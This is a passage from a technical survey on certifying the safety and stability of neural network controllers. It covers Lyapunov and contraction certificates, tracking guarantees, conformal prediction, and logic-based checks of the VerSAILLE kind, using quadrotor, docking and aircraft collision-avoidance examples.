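Guessing V is easy with one state variable and hard with six. Researchers therefore usually train V, either as a second neural network or as a quadratic function with adjustable coefficients, at the same time as the controller. The common recipe is counterexample-guided synthesis:

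1. Train the controller and V until the conditions hold at a sample of states.
2. Search the box for a state where they fail.
3. Add any such state to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds nothing, run a verifier over the whole box. If it finds a violation, return to step 3.

If we ask for ρ = 3.6 in the toy loop, the search might return x = 3.55, where V rises to 3.56. Training can't fix that while the command is limited to 0.7, so the region has to shrink. But training can shrink the region too far. If V is at least ρ almost everywhere, the condition holds almost everywhere and the certificate is worthless, so the training objective has to reward a large region.

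In earlier versions of the cycle, a computationally demanding solver often did the searching. Yang and colleagues instead used gradient-based search on graphics processors and ran the verifier only after training. Their controllers have two to four hidden layers of eight neurons each. One flies a simulated quadrotor in a vertical plane using distance readings from a lidar sensor, so it never receives the true state. Another small network estimates the state, and the certificate has to cover four state variables and four estimation errors. Verification took 8.9 hours. Yang and colleagues describe the quadrotor controller and a similar one for a pendulum as the first neural controllers with certified stability that work from partial measurements.

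Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, attributed such long verification times to training that removes violations only at individual states. The verifier has to bound the violation over whole boxes of states, which can be hard even when the network does well at individual states. Their method computes an upper bound on the violation over each box during training and lowers that bound by gradient descent. It splits in two any box that it cannot yet verify, and the verifier later starts from the final collection of boxes.

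In the table, the last column gives the certified region of Shi and colleagues as a share of the box they searched.

| System | State variables | Verification, Yang and colleagues | Verification, Shi and colleagues | Share of box certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path, wide steering range | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 52% |
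| Cart and pole | 4 | None | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | None | 16 s | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.1% |

Training was faster than with Yang and colleagues' method for the two systems with two state variables, but slower for the angle-only pendulum and both quadrotors. Training and verification together took 1.5 hours for the six-variable quadrotor, compared with 1.2 hours for the older method, and 2.8 hours for the lidar quadrotor, compared with 9. For the lidar quadrotor, the verifier still had to check 2.7 billion pieces, and it timed out after 12 hours when it started from the undivided box.

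Shi and colleagues also report that the certified region for the lidar quadrotor is 164 times larger than before. The ratio compares eight-dimensional volumes, so it corresponds to a region about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The small shares at the bottom of the table are also less bad than they look, because a box with 43% of the full width in each of eight directions has 0.1% of the volume.

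### Certificates for reaching a goal safely

The docking proof described earlier, in which one spacecraft approaches another, did not establish that the first craft ever arrives. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, supplied that missing part for a similar controller. They combined a Lyapunov and a barrier function into one function V with three conditions:

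- V is at most β at every allowed start.
- V is at least α at every unsafe state, where α is larger than β.
- From any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, V falls by at least ε in one step.

V therefore never climbs from β to α, so the craft stays safe. If V also has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling by ε forever, so the craft must reach the goal. The proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, so V could need ten million steps to fall by 1, although simulated dockings with networks of similar size took 50 to 60 steps. The conditions also don't require the craft to stay at the goal, so the guarantee is weaker than convergence.

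The controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and V is a network with two hidden layers of 30. Mandal and colleagues ran the training cycle with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and allowed 12 hours per attempt. For starting positions within 1 to 5 metres of the target in each direction, the standard method succeeded once in 25 attempts. They then fixed V by hand at the goal and at unsafe states, so that training only had to shape it in between, and the method worked for starting positions within up to 3 metres.

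Beyond that they proved the approach in stages. One controller and certificate cover the final approach. The next pair starts farther out and only has to reach the region that the previous certificate covers, where the previous controller takes over. With five stages they certified starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction. This took about 5.7 hours, counting the fastest of five parallel attempts at each stage. (The docking benchmark that no competition tool could prove starts at least 99 metres out, so this result doesn't settle it.)

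### Solvers that reason about formulas

Branch and bound over boxes is not the only way to check the conditions. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, can search for V and prove that it falls in the same computation. The method needs an exact description of the loop in polynomials, and ReLU has one: y = ReLU(z) exactly when

y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0

The solver then looks for a V whose decrease can be written as a sum of squares, plus terms that these constraints keep from being negative. Near zero in the toy loop, V(x) = x² decreases by 0.75x² per step, which is a square and so cannot be negative. Detailleur and colleagues extend this approach to recurrent networks, which have internal memory, and improve its estimates of the region of attraction. If the system converges from every state in an unbounded space, this approach can prove it, unlike the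 box-based tools. The plant must be polynomial, however. An activation function such as tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so it has to be enclosed loosely or replaced with a similar function that does.

SMT solvers treat the check as a logic problem and try to prove that no state violates the condition. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses an SMT solver for plants whose equations are partly unknown. The method assumes that the plant is a weighted sum of known functions and works out the weights from measurements. For the toy plant, the known functions would be x and u, and two suitable noise-free readings are enough to recover the factors 1.2 and 1. With noisy data, many sets of weights fit, so the certificate has to work for all of them. Hu and colleagues point out that solvers that handle sines and tanh need a bounded region, because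 the problem is undecidable over an unbounded one.

Mixed-integer programming encodes each unstable ReLU neuron with a variable that is 0 or 1. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use it with networks whose structure guarantees part of the certificate. Their most successful design satisfies

(μ²/2)·|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2)·|x|²

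for two constants μ and ν chosen in advance. V is then automatically zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and only the fall needs checking. On a pendulum, this design certified an average area of 132, compared with 60 for a plain quadratic V. They then enlarged the checked box ring by ring without retraining, which raised the averages to 821 and 324. But on the path-following vehicle the quadratic function did better after this expansion, with 56 against 24. A more flexible V doesn't always give a larger region.

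The pendulum has the same dimensions and motor limit as the one in the table above, for which Shi and colleagues certified an area of 505 within the same starting box. The results differ partly because Ledesma Martin and Pauli still require V to decrease throughout the box and keep only a level set that fits inside it.

| Method | Plants it accepts | Region | What it has reached |
|---|---|---|---|
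| Semidefinite programming | Polynomial | Bounded or unbounded | Large networks, according to its developers |
| SMT solver for general nonlinear functions | Most smooth functions | Bounded | Two state variables in early work that also trained the controller |
| Marabou | Linear or piecewise linear | Bounded | Four state variables, 40 hidden neurons in the controller, hours per stage including training |
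| Mixed-integer programming | Nonlinear, after bounding by linear functions | Bounded | Four state variables, 448 s |
| Branch and bound with linear bounds | Most functions | Box | Eight state variables, 16 hidden neurons in the controller, 0.8 hours |

These figures come from different systems, so they allow only a rough comparison. Yang and colleagues compared mixed-integer programming and alpha-beta-CROWN directly by using both to verify another group's trained models. For the pendulum, mixed-integer programming took 7.8 seconds and alpha-beta-CROWN took 11.3, mostly start-up time. For the cart and pole, they took 448 and 129 seconds, respectively.

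### Close to the rest point

The required decrease in V shrinks to zero at the rest point, so even a tiny error in the bounds can make the proof fail there. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the rest point, and acknowledge that their result then doesn't establish convergence to the point itself.

Suppose the toy network gave no command while |e| was below 0.005, its usual command from 0.01 upward, and something in between for errors between those values. A check that left out |x| < 0.01 would pass. Yet the state would never settle at zero, because it grows by a fifth per step whenever it gets within 0.005. The harm is small here, since one step from inside the neighbourhood leads at most to 0.012, which still satisfies a specification with ε = 0.05. But reaching that conclusion requires also checking where a step from the neighbourhood can land. In continuous time,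 Li and colleagues avoid this extra check by leaving out a small level set of V. A run cannot leave that set, because it would have to pass through states where V is falling.

Allowing a numerical tolerance has a similar effect. One example query in the tutorial by Li and colleagues allows a violation of up to 10⁻⁶ with κ = 0.1. By the same reasoning as for disturbances, this guarantees only that V ends up at or below about 10⁻⁵. Hu and colleagues remove this limitation by using the SMT solver outside a small ball and analysing a linear approximation of the loop inside it.

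A mistake in this step can leave much of the state space unchecked. An earlier group meant to leave out only the states of a six-variable aircraft in which every variable was below 0.1, which is a millionth of the volume of a box that extends to 1. Yang and colleagues found that the code left out every state in which any variable was below 0.1, which is 47% of the volume. After the group corrected the error, training no longer produced a controller that passed.

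### Between discrete and continuous time

Yang, Shi, Ledesma Martin and their colleagues certify discrete-time models, which they obtain by approximating the plant's motion over steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds. The certificates don't cover what happens between steps. A continuous-time certificate covers every moment, but it assumes the controller also updates at every moment.

That assumption can hide a failure. For example, the continuous version of the toy plant is ẋ ≈ 0.182x + 0.912u. With the controller u = −3x and no limit on the command, continuous updates give ẋ ≈ −2.55x, and |x| is a valid Lyapunov function. If the controller instead runs once a second and holds its command between readings, the state becomes 1.2x − 3x = −1.8x at the next reading, and it diverges.

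In discrete time, a state can jump out of a box without ever being on its boundary, so the query above includes the condition g(x) ∈ B. In continuous time, it is enough to check that the motion does not point outward wherever the level set touches a face of the box.

### When the search for a certificate fails

A failed check shows that one particular V is not a certificate for the chosen region, but the loop may still be stable. For example, the plant from the discussion of wrapping rotates its state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a fifth at every step, so every run converges. If V is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, it rises from 1 to 1.13 in one step from the state (1, 1), and a verifier would correctly report a violation. If V is the ordinary distance from the origin, it falls by 20% at every step, which immediately proves convergence.

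A counterexample to the one-step check therefore leaves open whether the controller is at fault. Showing that it is requires a run that fails, such as a confirmed run into an unsafe state in a reachability analysis. After a counterexample, the engineer can try another V, a smaller region or, as Shi and colleagues suggest, more training. They also warn that verification may be infeasible when the system has too many state variables.

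## Can tracking of a moving target be certified?

The certificates described so far prove that a loop converges to one fixed state. Most vehicles must follow a moving target, which a stable loop can still fail to do. The ideal specification requires the loop to follow every target in a class R.

### Why stability at one point is not enough

The toy loop settles 0.2 too high when the target r is 0.5. When r = 1, it settles at 1.4, which is 0.4 too high.

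Subtracting r(k+1) from both sides of the plant's equation shows why:

e(k+1) = 1.2e(k) + π(e(k)) + w(k) + [1.2r(k) − r(k+1)]

The bracket is zero when the target is zero. When the target is 1, the bracket acts as a constant push of 0.2. The controller can cancel it by adding the opposite amount to its command:

u(k) = π(x(k) − r(k)) + r(k+1) − 1.2r(k)

Engineers call the added part feedforward. For a constant target of 1 it is −0.2, the command that keeps a state of 1 from growing. With feedforward, the error obeys e(k+1) = 1.2e(k) + π(e(k)) + w(k), the same equation as the loop with a target of zero, so every result about that loop also applies to the tracking error. With pushes of up to 0.1 and an initial error of at most 2.9, the error never exceeds 3 and eventually stays within 0.21, however the target moves. This assumes that the controller receives each target value one step ahead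 and that the actuator can deliver the whole command.

The terms cancel completely only because the plant is linear. For a pendulum, the effect of a 10-degree error depends on the angle at which it occurs, so an equation for the error must also include that angle.

Sometimes a model can describe the system relative to the target, so that the target stays fixed in the model's coordinates. Ledesma Martin and Pauli certify a path-following vehicle modeled this way. Following the path means holding the state at zero, so an ordinary Lyapunov function is enough. The certificate then covers only the path built into the equations, not a class of paths.

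### Which targets can the plant follow?

If the actuator limits the command to |u| ≤ 0.7, no controller can hold the toy state at 4, which takes u = −0.8, or make it follow a target that jumps from 0 to 1 in one step, which takes u = 1. No network can satisfy a specification that includes such targets, so retraining won't help.

A target is feasible if some allowed sequence of commands would make the undisturbed plant follow it exactly. In the toy plant, this means |r(k+1) − 1.2r(k)| ≤ 0.7 at every step, so a constant target is feasible only if it lies between −3.5 and 3.5. With several state variables, the parts of the target must also be consistent with each other. For example, a drone's target position can't change while its target velocity is zero.

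A target can be feasible and still leave none of the command for corrections. Holding the state at 3.5 uses the entire command, so the state never returns after an upward push, however small. At a target of 1, feedforward uses 0.2 of the 0.7, and the controller can recover from errors of less than 2.5 above the target, compared with 3.5 when the target is zero. The class R therefore has to leave some of the command available for corrections.

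Real targets often come from a planner that ignores these limits. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) deals with neural planners, whose trajectories are typically infeasible. The method trains one small tracking controller that takes the planned trajectory as an input, then computes over-approximated reachable sets for the closed loop under one fixed plan. The same network is used for many plans, but each new plan needs its own proof. This is much weaker than a guarantee for all r in R, although it may be enough for a robot that has time to check each plan before it moves.

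### From a disturbance bound to an error bound

A proof that covers many targets at once needs a property that doesn't single out one rest point. The usual choice is contraction. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, define it for a set of states that the loop never leaves. If f is one step of the closed loop, there must be a distance d and a factor ρ below 1 such that

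d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ρ·d(x, y) for every x and y in the set

So any two runs that start in the set approach each other. If the target moves, f changes from step to step, and the same ρ must hold for every f.

With ordinary distance, an error bound follows in a few lines. Let r be a run of the undisturbed loop, let x be a run with pushes of at most W, and write E(k) = |x(k) − r(k)|. One step multiplies the distance by at most ρ, and the push adds at most W:

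E(k+1) ≤ ρE(k) + W

Applying this k times gives

E(k) ≤ ρᵏE(0) + W(1 + ρ + … + ρᵏ⁻¹) ≤ ρᵏE(0) + W/(1 − ρ)

The first term dies out, so in the long run the error is at most W/(1 − ρ).

The derivation requires the target to be a run of the loop, meaning that a state that starts on the target stays on it. Feedforward ensures this. Without feedforward, contraction still brings the runs together, but not necessarily on the target. In the toy loop with r = 1, they come together at 1.4 instead of 1. The formula predicts this gap, since a constant push of 0.2 with ρ = 0.5 gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

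The factor 0.5 holds in the toy loop as long as both errors are at most 1 in size, where the command is −0.7e. With W = 0.1, the long-run bound is 0.2, and a run that starts with an error of 0.8 has an error of at most 0.21 after six steps. Beyond 1, the command no longer varies with the error, so the distance between two errors grows by a fifth at each step. For example, errors of 2 and 3 become 1.7 and 2.9, then 1.34 and 2.78, so the distance between them grows from 1 to 1.2 to 1.44, even though both errors eventually go to zero.

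Inside the smaller region, we can prove the whole ideal specification for moving targets. The safe set is [−1, 1], and the actuator's limit is |u| ≤ 0.7. We allow every target with |r(k)| ≤ 0.6 and |r(k+1) − 1.2r(k)| ≤ 0.42, every start within 0.4 of r(0), and disturbances of up to 0.1. An error of at most 0.4 is followed by one of at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the error never exceeds 0.4. The state therefore stays in [−1, 1], and the command is at most 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.42 = 0.7. From step 5 onwards, the error is below 0.21 for every allowed start, target and disturbance. The only change from the original formula is that the allowed starts depend on where the target begins.

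### Measuring distance differently

The toy loop converges from every start between −3.5 and 3.5, so a contraction proof that stops at 1 misses most of the region. The proof can cover the whole region if each small length near x is weighted by 1/(3.5 − |x|)², which makes lengths count for more towards the edge. The states 2 and 3 are then 1/0.5 − 1/1.5 = 1.33 apart. One step later they are at 1.7 and 2.9, which are 1.11 apart, or five sixths of the earlier distance. Above 1, each step stretches unweighted lengths by 1.2 but divides the weight by 1.44, so weighted lengths shrink by a factor of 1.2/1.44 = 5/6. Between −1 and 1, unweighted lengths halve and the weight doesn't rise. The loop with a target of zero therefore contracts with factor 5/6 over the whole interval.

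This weighting is a contraction metric. With several state variables, a matrix M(x) replaces the weight, and a small displacement δ from x has length √(δᵀM(x)δ). The distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them. For a continuous loop ẋ = f(x), the condition to verify at every x in the region is

Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2cM ⪯ 0

A is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, which determines how a small displacement changes. The matrix Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the motion, and ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. With one variable and a constant M, the condition is A ≤ −c, so small displacements shrink at rate c or faster.

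If the eigenvalues of M lie between a and b, converting the error bound back to ordinary distance loosens it by a factor of √(b/a). On [−3, 3], the weights in the toy example range from 0.08 to 4, a factor of 49. With pushes of 0.1, the long-run bound becomes 49 × 0.1/(1 − 5/6), or about 29, while the true figure is 0.2. A metric that proves convergence over a wide region can give a useless error bound, so a practical proof would switch to ordinary distance once the error is small.

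Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, points out that every run starting on a path between the two initial states must stay inside the verified box, not just the two runs being compared. This is because the proof adds up small displacements along that path. A convex invariant set inside the box is sufficient. Preciado's method certifies metrics with arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction, but only for systems without a controller to design.

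### Certified contraction for neural controllers

The matrix condition requires derivatives, and a loop with ReLU neurons doesn't have them everywhere. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) avoid derivatives by comparing each state x with its neighbours x + δ, for all δ in a small box. If every such pair gets closer in one step, so do distant pairs, because a path between them can be split into short pieces. This pairwise condition has the same "or" form as the Lyapunov query, so alpha-beta-CROWN can check it. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues includes it as an example.

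They tested it on a pendulum with a neural controller and Lyapunov function that Yang and colleagues had already trained. The metric they learned covers 89% of the known region of attraction, while a constant metric gave no useful region. They describe this as the first certified contraction metric for such a neural-controlled system. Verification took 5.8 hours, compared with at most five minutes for three two-variable systems without a network controller. It is difficult partly because the verifier has to search over x and δ together, which doubles the number of dimensions. The pendulum's target was fixed, so the result is a step towards certifying tracking but does not yet do so.

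*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) trains the controller and the metric together. The method divides the region into boxes, uses interval arithmetic to bound every entry of the condition's matrix over each box, and trains until the bounds prove the condition everywhere in the region. For a pendulum with limited torque, the certified region reaches about 160 degrees either side of upright. Davydov writes out the analysis for c = 0, which guarantees only that distances don't grow. A long-run bound on tracking error requires a positive rate, and Davydov notes that the analysis works equally well in that case.

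A 2026 sequel handles moving targets. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, use the tracking law

u = π(x) − π(x′) + u′

Here x′ is the target state and u′ is the command that would make the undisturbed plant follow it. When x = x′, the network's two outputs cancel, leaving only u′, so the target trajectory is also a trajectory of the undisturbed closed loop.

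Harapanahalli and colleagues make the check tighter in two ways. First, they rearrange the matrix condition so that related terms combine before the tool multiplies them. This helps because interval bounds lose precision when a quantity appears several times, which also made the toy loop's computed sets grow. In their one-variable example, the standard form gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which doesn't prove contraction, while the rearranged form gives −5 to 0, which does. Second, they find the largest eigenvalue that any matrix within the bounds can have. For ten state variables, trying every combination of extreme entries would take 2¹⁰⁰ cases, but a theorem by Rohn reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

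The test system is a quadrotor with ten state variables: three positions, three velocities, thrust and three angles. The controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The certified region allows positions from −10 to 10 and velocities from −5 to 5 in each direction, thrust within a third of its hovering value, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees, and yaw up to 90 degrees. Training and certification together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The contraction rate is 0.1 per second, so the distance to the target halves about every seven seconds.

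The theorem covers every feasible target surrounded by a tube of some fixed radius that lies inside the certified region, and every start inside that tube. These targets form a class R, and the guarantee has no time limit. The theorem also requires that the metric not vary in any direction in which the commands push. This is because the term u′ − π(x′) pushes all states equally, which preserves ordinary distances but can change weighted ones. Under the toy weights, for instance, the states 0 and 1 are 0.11 apart, and shifting both by 1 puts them 0.27 apart. For the quadrotor, the metric can depend on position and velocity but not on thrust or the angles.

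The tube can be much smaller than the region suggests. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple rule. If a ball of ordinary radius R̄ around the target always fits inside the region, the guarantee covers starts within √(a/b)·R̄ of the target. They trained with a = 1 and b = 50, which makes the factor about 1/7. A hovering quadrotor has a margin of 0.39 radians in roll and pitch, so the rule covers starts within about 0.056 of the target, measured in a distance that combines positions, velocities and angles. Those starts can be tilted by at most about 3 degrees, in a region where positions span 20 units. The exact tube may be larger, but finding it requires computing shortest paths under the metric, which is hard. The controller did far better in simulation, where runs from 100 random starts across the region all settled onto a knot-shaped trajectory, including some that left the region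 on the way.

The theorem also leaves out disturbances. The derivation above, adapted to continuous time, gives a long-run error of up to W√(b/a)/c. For these constants, that is about 71 times the disturbance, and the tube has to be wide enough to contain this error. Harapanahalli and colleagues list limits on the command and invariance of the whole region as future work. The command limit looks easier because an ordinary output bound on π over the region would limit π(x) − π(x′), and the rest of the command is known in advance.

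For a linear plant, the region can be the entire state space. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) derives matrix inequalities under which any two undisturbed runs converge to each other, wherever they start. The toy loop cannot satisfy them because it diverges from 3.6. The method scales to networks with 5,000 layers and also bounds how strongly a difference in inputs affects the states. In a spacecraft-docking example with four state variables and thrusters that may be off by 5%, it gives a gain of 1.23. Over a long run, the root-mean-square difference between two runs is then at most 1.23 times that between their disturbances, though the difference at a given moment can be larger.

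The docking study has no moving target, but its bound could apply to tracking because feedforward thrust enters the equations in the same place as the disturbance. The target would then not be an exact trajectory of the closed loop, because the thrusters are uncertain. The model also has no thrust limit. Wang, Seiler and colleagues show by counterexample that trajectories can converge to each other without settling anywhere.

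### Safe sets around one reference

Many tasks involve a single trajectory, called the reference, that an engineer plans in advance. In *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019) surrounded a reference with a cylinder of fixed radius and required the vehicle to stay inside it until it reached a goal. They trained small networks to imitate a slower, optimization-based controller, searched for runs that left the cylinder, and added the optimizer's commands along those runs to the training data.

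The search follows gradients back from the point where a run comes closest to the boundary. For each of ten quadrotor networks, 250 gradient-guided runs found between 7 and 47 failures, while 250 random runs found none. Training succeeded in 44 of 50 cases, but success meant only that the search had stopped finding failures. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan left a formal proof to future work.

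*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed cylinder with sets computed backwards from the goal. From every state in one set, some allowed command leads into the next set under any allowed disturbance. Suppose the toy state has to end within 0.5 of zero, with commands of up to 0.7 and pushes of up to 0.1. One step earlier, the command has to bring 1.2x within 0.4 of zero, leaving room for the push, so |x| can be at most (0.4 + 0.7)/1.2 = 0.92. The limits for the two steps before that are 1.26 and 1.55, and earlier limits approach 3, so the sets form a funnel that narrows towards the goal.

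The funnel guarantees that a good command exists, but the network may not choose it. At x = 0.92 the toy network's command is −0.64 instead of the −0.7 needed, and the next state can be as high as 0.56, outside the final set. Xu and colleagues train their network to aim for the centre of the next set, but they state that this gives no formal guarantee of safe tracking. They considered reachability tools impractical for the number of steps involved, so they used statistics instead.

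### What a 99.9% guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues use conformal prediction, which turns a batch of test runs into a probability for the next run. Each run's score is the total distance by which it strays outside safe boxes around the reference or misses the goal, so a score of zero means success. They simulated 1,000 runs of a car model with three state variables, and every run scored zero.

If we draw one more run in the same way, then before anyone looks at the results, each of the 1,001 runs is equally likely to have the worst score. The chance that the new run is strictly worse than all the others is therefore at most 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. So a new run avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal with probability at least 99.9%, which is the stated guarantee.

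The probability depends on how the runs are drawn. Xu and colleagues drew starting states uniformly from the first set of the funnel and drew disturbances independently and uniformly at every step. They allowed disturbances up to three times the bound given for the car, which made the test harder, but independent disturbances tend to cancel out. In the toy loop near zero, a constant disturbance of 0.1 produces an error of 0.2, while independent random disturbances of up to 0.1 produce a typical error of only about 0.07. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a steady crosswind or runs that always start from the same unfavorable state.

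The 99.9% is also an average over possible test batches. A controller that fails in 0.3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so passing them all doesn't show that the controller's failure rate is below 0.1%. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with starting sets enlarged by 10%, 20% and 30%, again without a failure. Each repetition supports a separate statement about its own distribution of starting states, for one reference and a fixed number of steps.

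The table compares these results with the ideal specification. Only Harapanahalli and colleagues prove tracking for a whole class of moving targets on a nonlinear plant.

| Result | Plant | Targets | Disturbances | Time | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan | Car and quadrotor models | One reference per network | Not part of the search | One run | No failure found |
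| Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | Pendulum, 2 variables | One fixed state | None | Unlimited | Proof |
| Xu and colleagues | Car, 3 variables | One reference per network | Random | One run | 99.9% probability |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor, 10 variables | Every feasible target with a tube inside the region | None | Unlimited | Proof |
| Wang, Seiler and colleagues | Linear docking model, 4 variables | None; compares pairs of runs | Bounded effect on average | Unlimited | Proof |

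## Can the proof be split into parts that tools can check?

Certificate checks are hard largely because one tool must analyze the plant's equations and the network together. Researchers have found two ways to divide the work. One is to prove a fact about the plant with control theory, so that the verifier only has to check a property of the network. The other is to split the task into stretches short enough for a reachability tool to handle.

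### Separating the plant from the network

The first split relies on a control envelope, the rule that lists the safe commands for each state. Suppose pushes of up to 0.1 act on the toy plant. Whenever |x| ≤ 3, we allow any command u with

|1.2x + u| ≤ 2.9

The next state is 1.2x + u + w, so its size is at most 2.9 + 0.1 = 3, and the rule applies again. Any controller that always picks a permitted command therefore keeps the state in [−3, 3] for ever, so this half of the proof doesn't depend on the network.

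The other half involves neither time nor disturbances. We have to show that for every x in [−3, 3],

−2.9 − 1.2x ≤ π(x) ≤ 2.9 − 1.2x

The sum 1.2x + π(x) is the next state without a push. Its maximum is exactly 2.9, at x = 3, and by symmetry its minimum is −2.9, at x = −3, so π passes the check with no margin.

This is an output bound whose limits vary with the input, and an ordinary open-loop verifier can check it. Unlike the plain output bounds discussed earlier, it implies something about the loop, because its limits come from the plant. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to repeat the second half of the proof.

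The envelope covers only safety. At x = 2 it permits a command of +0.5, which pushes the state outward to 2.9. A controller that did this would be safe but useless, so the tracking half of the ideal specification needs a separate proof.

### VerSAILLE: from a proved envelope to a network condition

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that mix computation with continuous motion. Such a program can set a variable, pick any value for it, test a condition, follow a differential equation for a while, or repeat. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. A claim about an envelope has the form

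start → [(envelope; plant)*] safe

where the star means "any number of times". An engineer proves it in a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, by finding an invariant that implies safety. The proof can work even when nobody can write down a solution to the differential equation.

Cruise control is their running example. A car is at distance p behind another and closes in at speed s, while the car in front keeps a constant speed. The rear car can brake at a rate of up to B and decides again at least every T seconds. Under full braking it stops closing in after a distance of s²/(2B), so the invariant is p > 0 and p ≥ s²/(2B). The envelope always permits full braking. It permits holding the current speed only if enough room will remain at the next decision:

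p − sT > s²/(2B)

A similar condition covers other accelerations.

An existing technique, ModelPlex, then converts the proved envelope into an arithmetic formula that relates the current state to the chosen command. The verifier has to show that whenever a state satisfies the invariant, the network's command satisfies this formula and is therefore permitted.

Teuber and colleagues proved that this check is enough. They write the network as a program in the same logic and call this program the network's mirror. If the check succeeds, every step the mirror can take is a step that the envelope allows, so the safety proof for the envelope carries over to the network. States outside the invariant don't matter because the loop never reaches them.

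### Mosaic: checking polynomial conditions

The cruise-control formula contains s² and several nested cases joined by "and" and "or". Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed arrangement. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which works around a linear verifier:

1. Mosaic adds linear constraints that bound each polynomial constraint from both sides, and keeps the original.
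2. It divides the inputs into pieces on which one linear query is enough.
3. The linear verifier lists every region of inputs where the network might break the condition. Within such a region no neuron is unstable, so the network is a linear formula.
4. A solver for polynomial arithmetic substitutes that linear formula into the original condition and discards false alarms.

The number of unknowns in the last step depends on how many inputs the network has, not how many neurons, which keeps the problem small. This step also makes Mosaic complete for ReLU networks. For one collision-avoidance network, multiplying out the whole condition would give up to 39 trillion combinations of linear constraints, whereas Mosaic, working piece by piece, produced about 19,000 queries.

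On cruise control with T = 0.1 and B = 100, the tool took 87 seconds to show that a network with 256 neurons was unsafe. About 3% of the network's inputs led to unsafe commands. One crash in simulation came from a bad decision near p = 5 and s = 25. Full braking there needs a distance of 3.125, but holding the speed for one more step leaves only 2.5.

Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, the tool proved the network safe for unlimited time, except in a small region at distances below 0.08, where a backup brake could take over. The proof took 124 seconds. They also ran four reachability tools on 0.009% of the same states. One took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and the other three were inconclusive.

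### Eight networks for vertical collision avoidance

The largest study concerns a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. It has one network for each previous advisory, with 270 ReLU neurons in six layers. The study reuses the envelope from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues about the aircraft system ACAS X.

Teuber and colleagues covered the full input range for an intruder in level flight: height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. Like earlier work, they left out "clear of conflict" advisories. (The competition's vertical benchmark covers only ten seconds.)

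| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | First counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | None | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | None | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
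| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

Listing every region of failure took most of the time, since the first counterexample always appeared within an hour and a half. Teuber and colleagues give a concrete near collision for each of the six unsafe networks. In one, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then tells the pilot to descend at the same rate instead, and the near collision follows six seconds later.

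The two safe verdicts hold for unlimited time, but they don't extend to intruders that are themselves climbing or descending, where Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both networks. The verdicts also don't guarantee that the whole system is safe, because each advisory determines which network runs next, and that network may be one of the other six.

### Later uses of the same split

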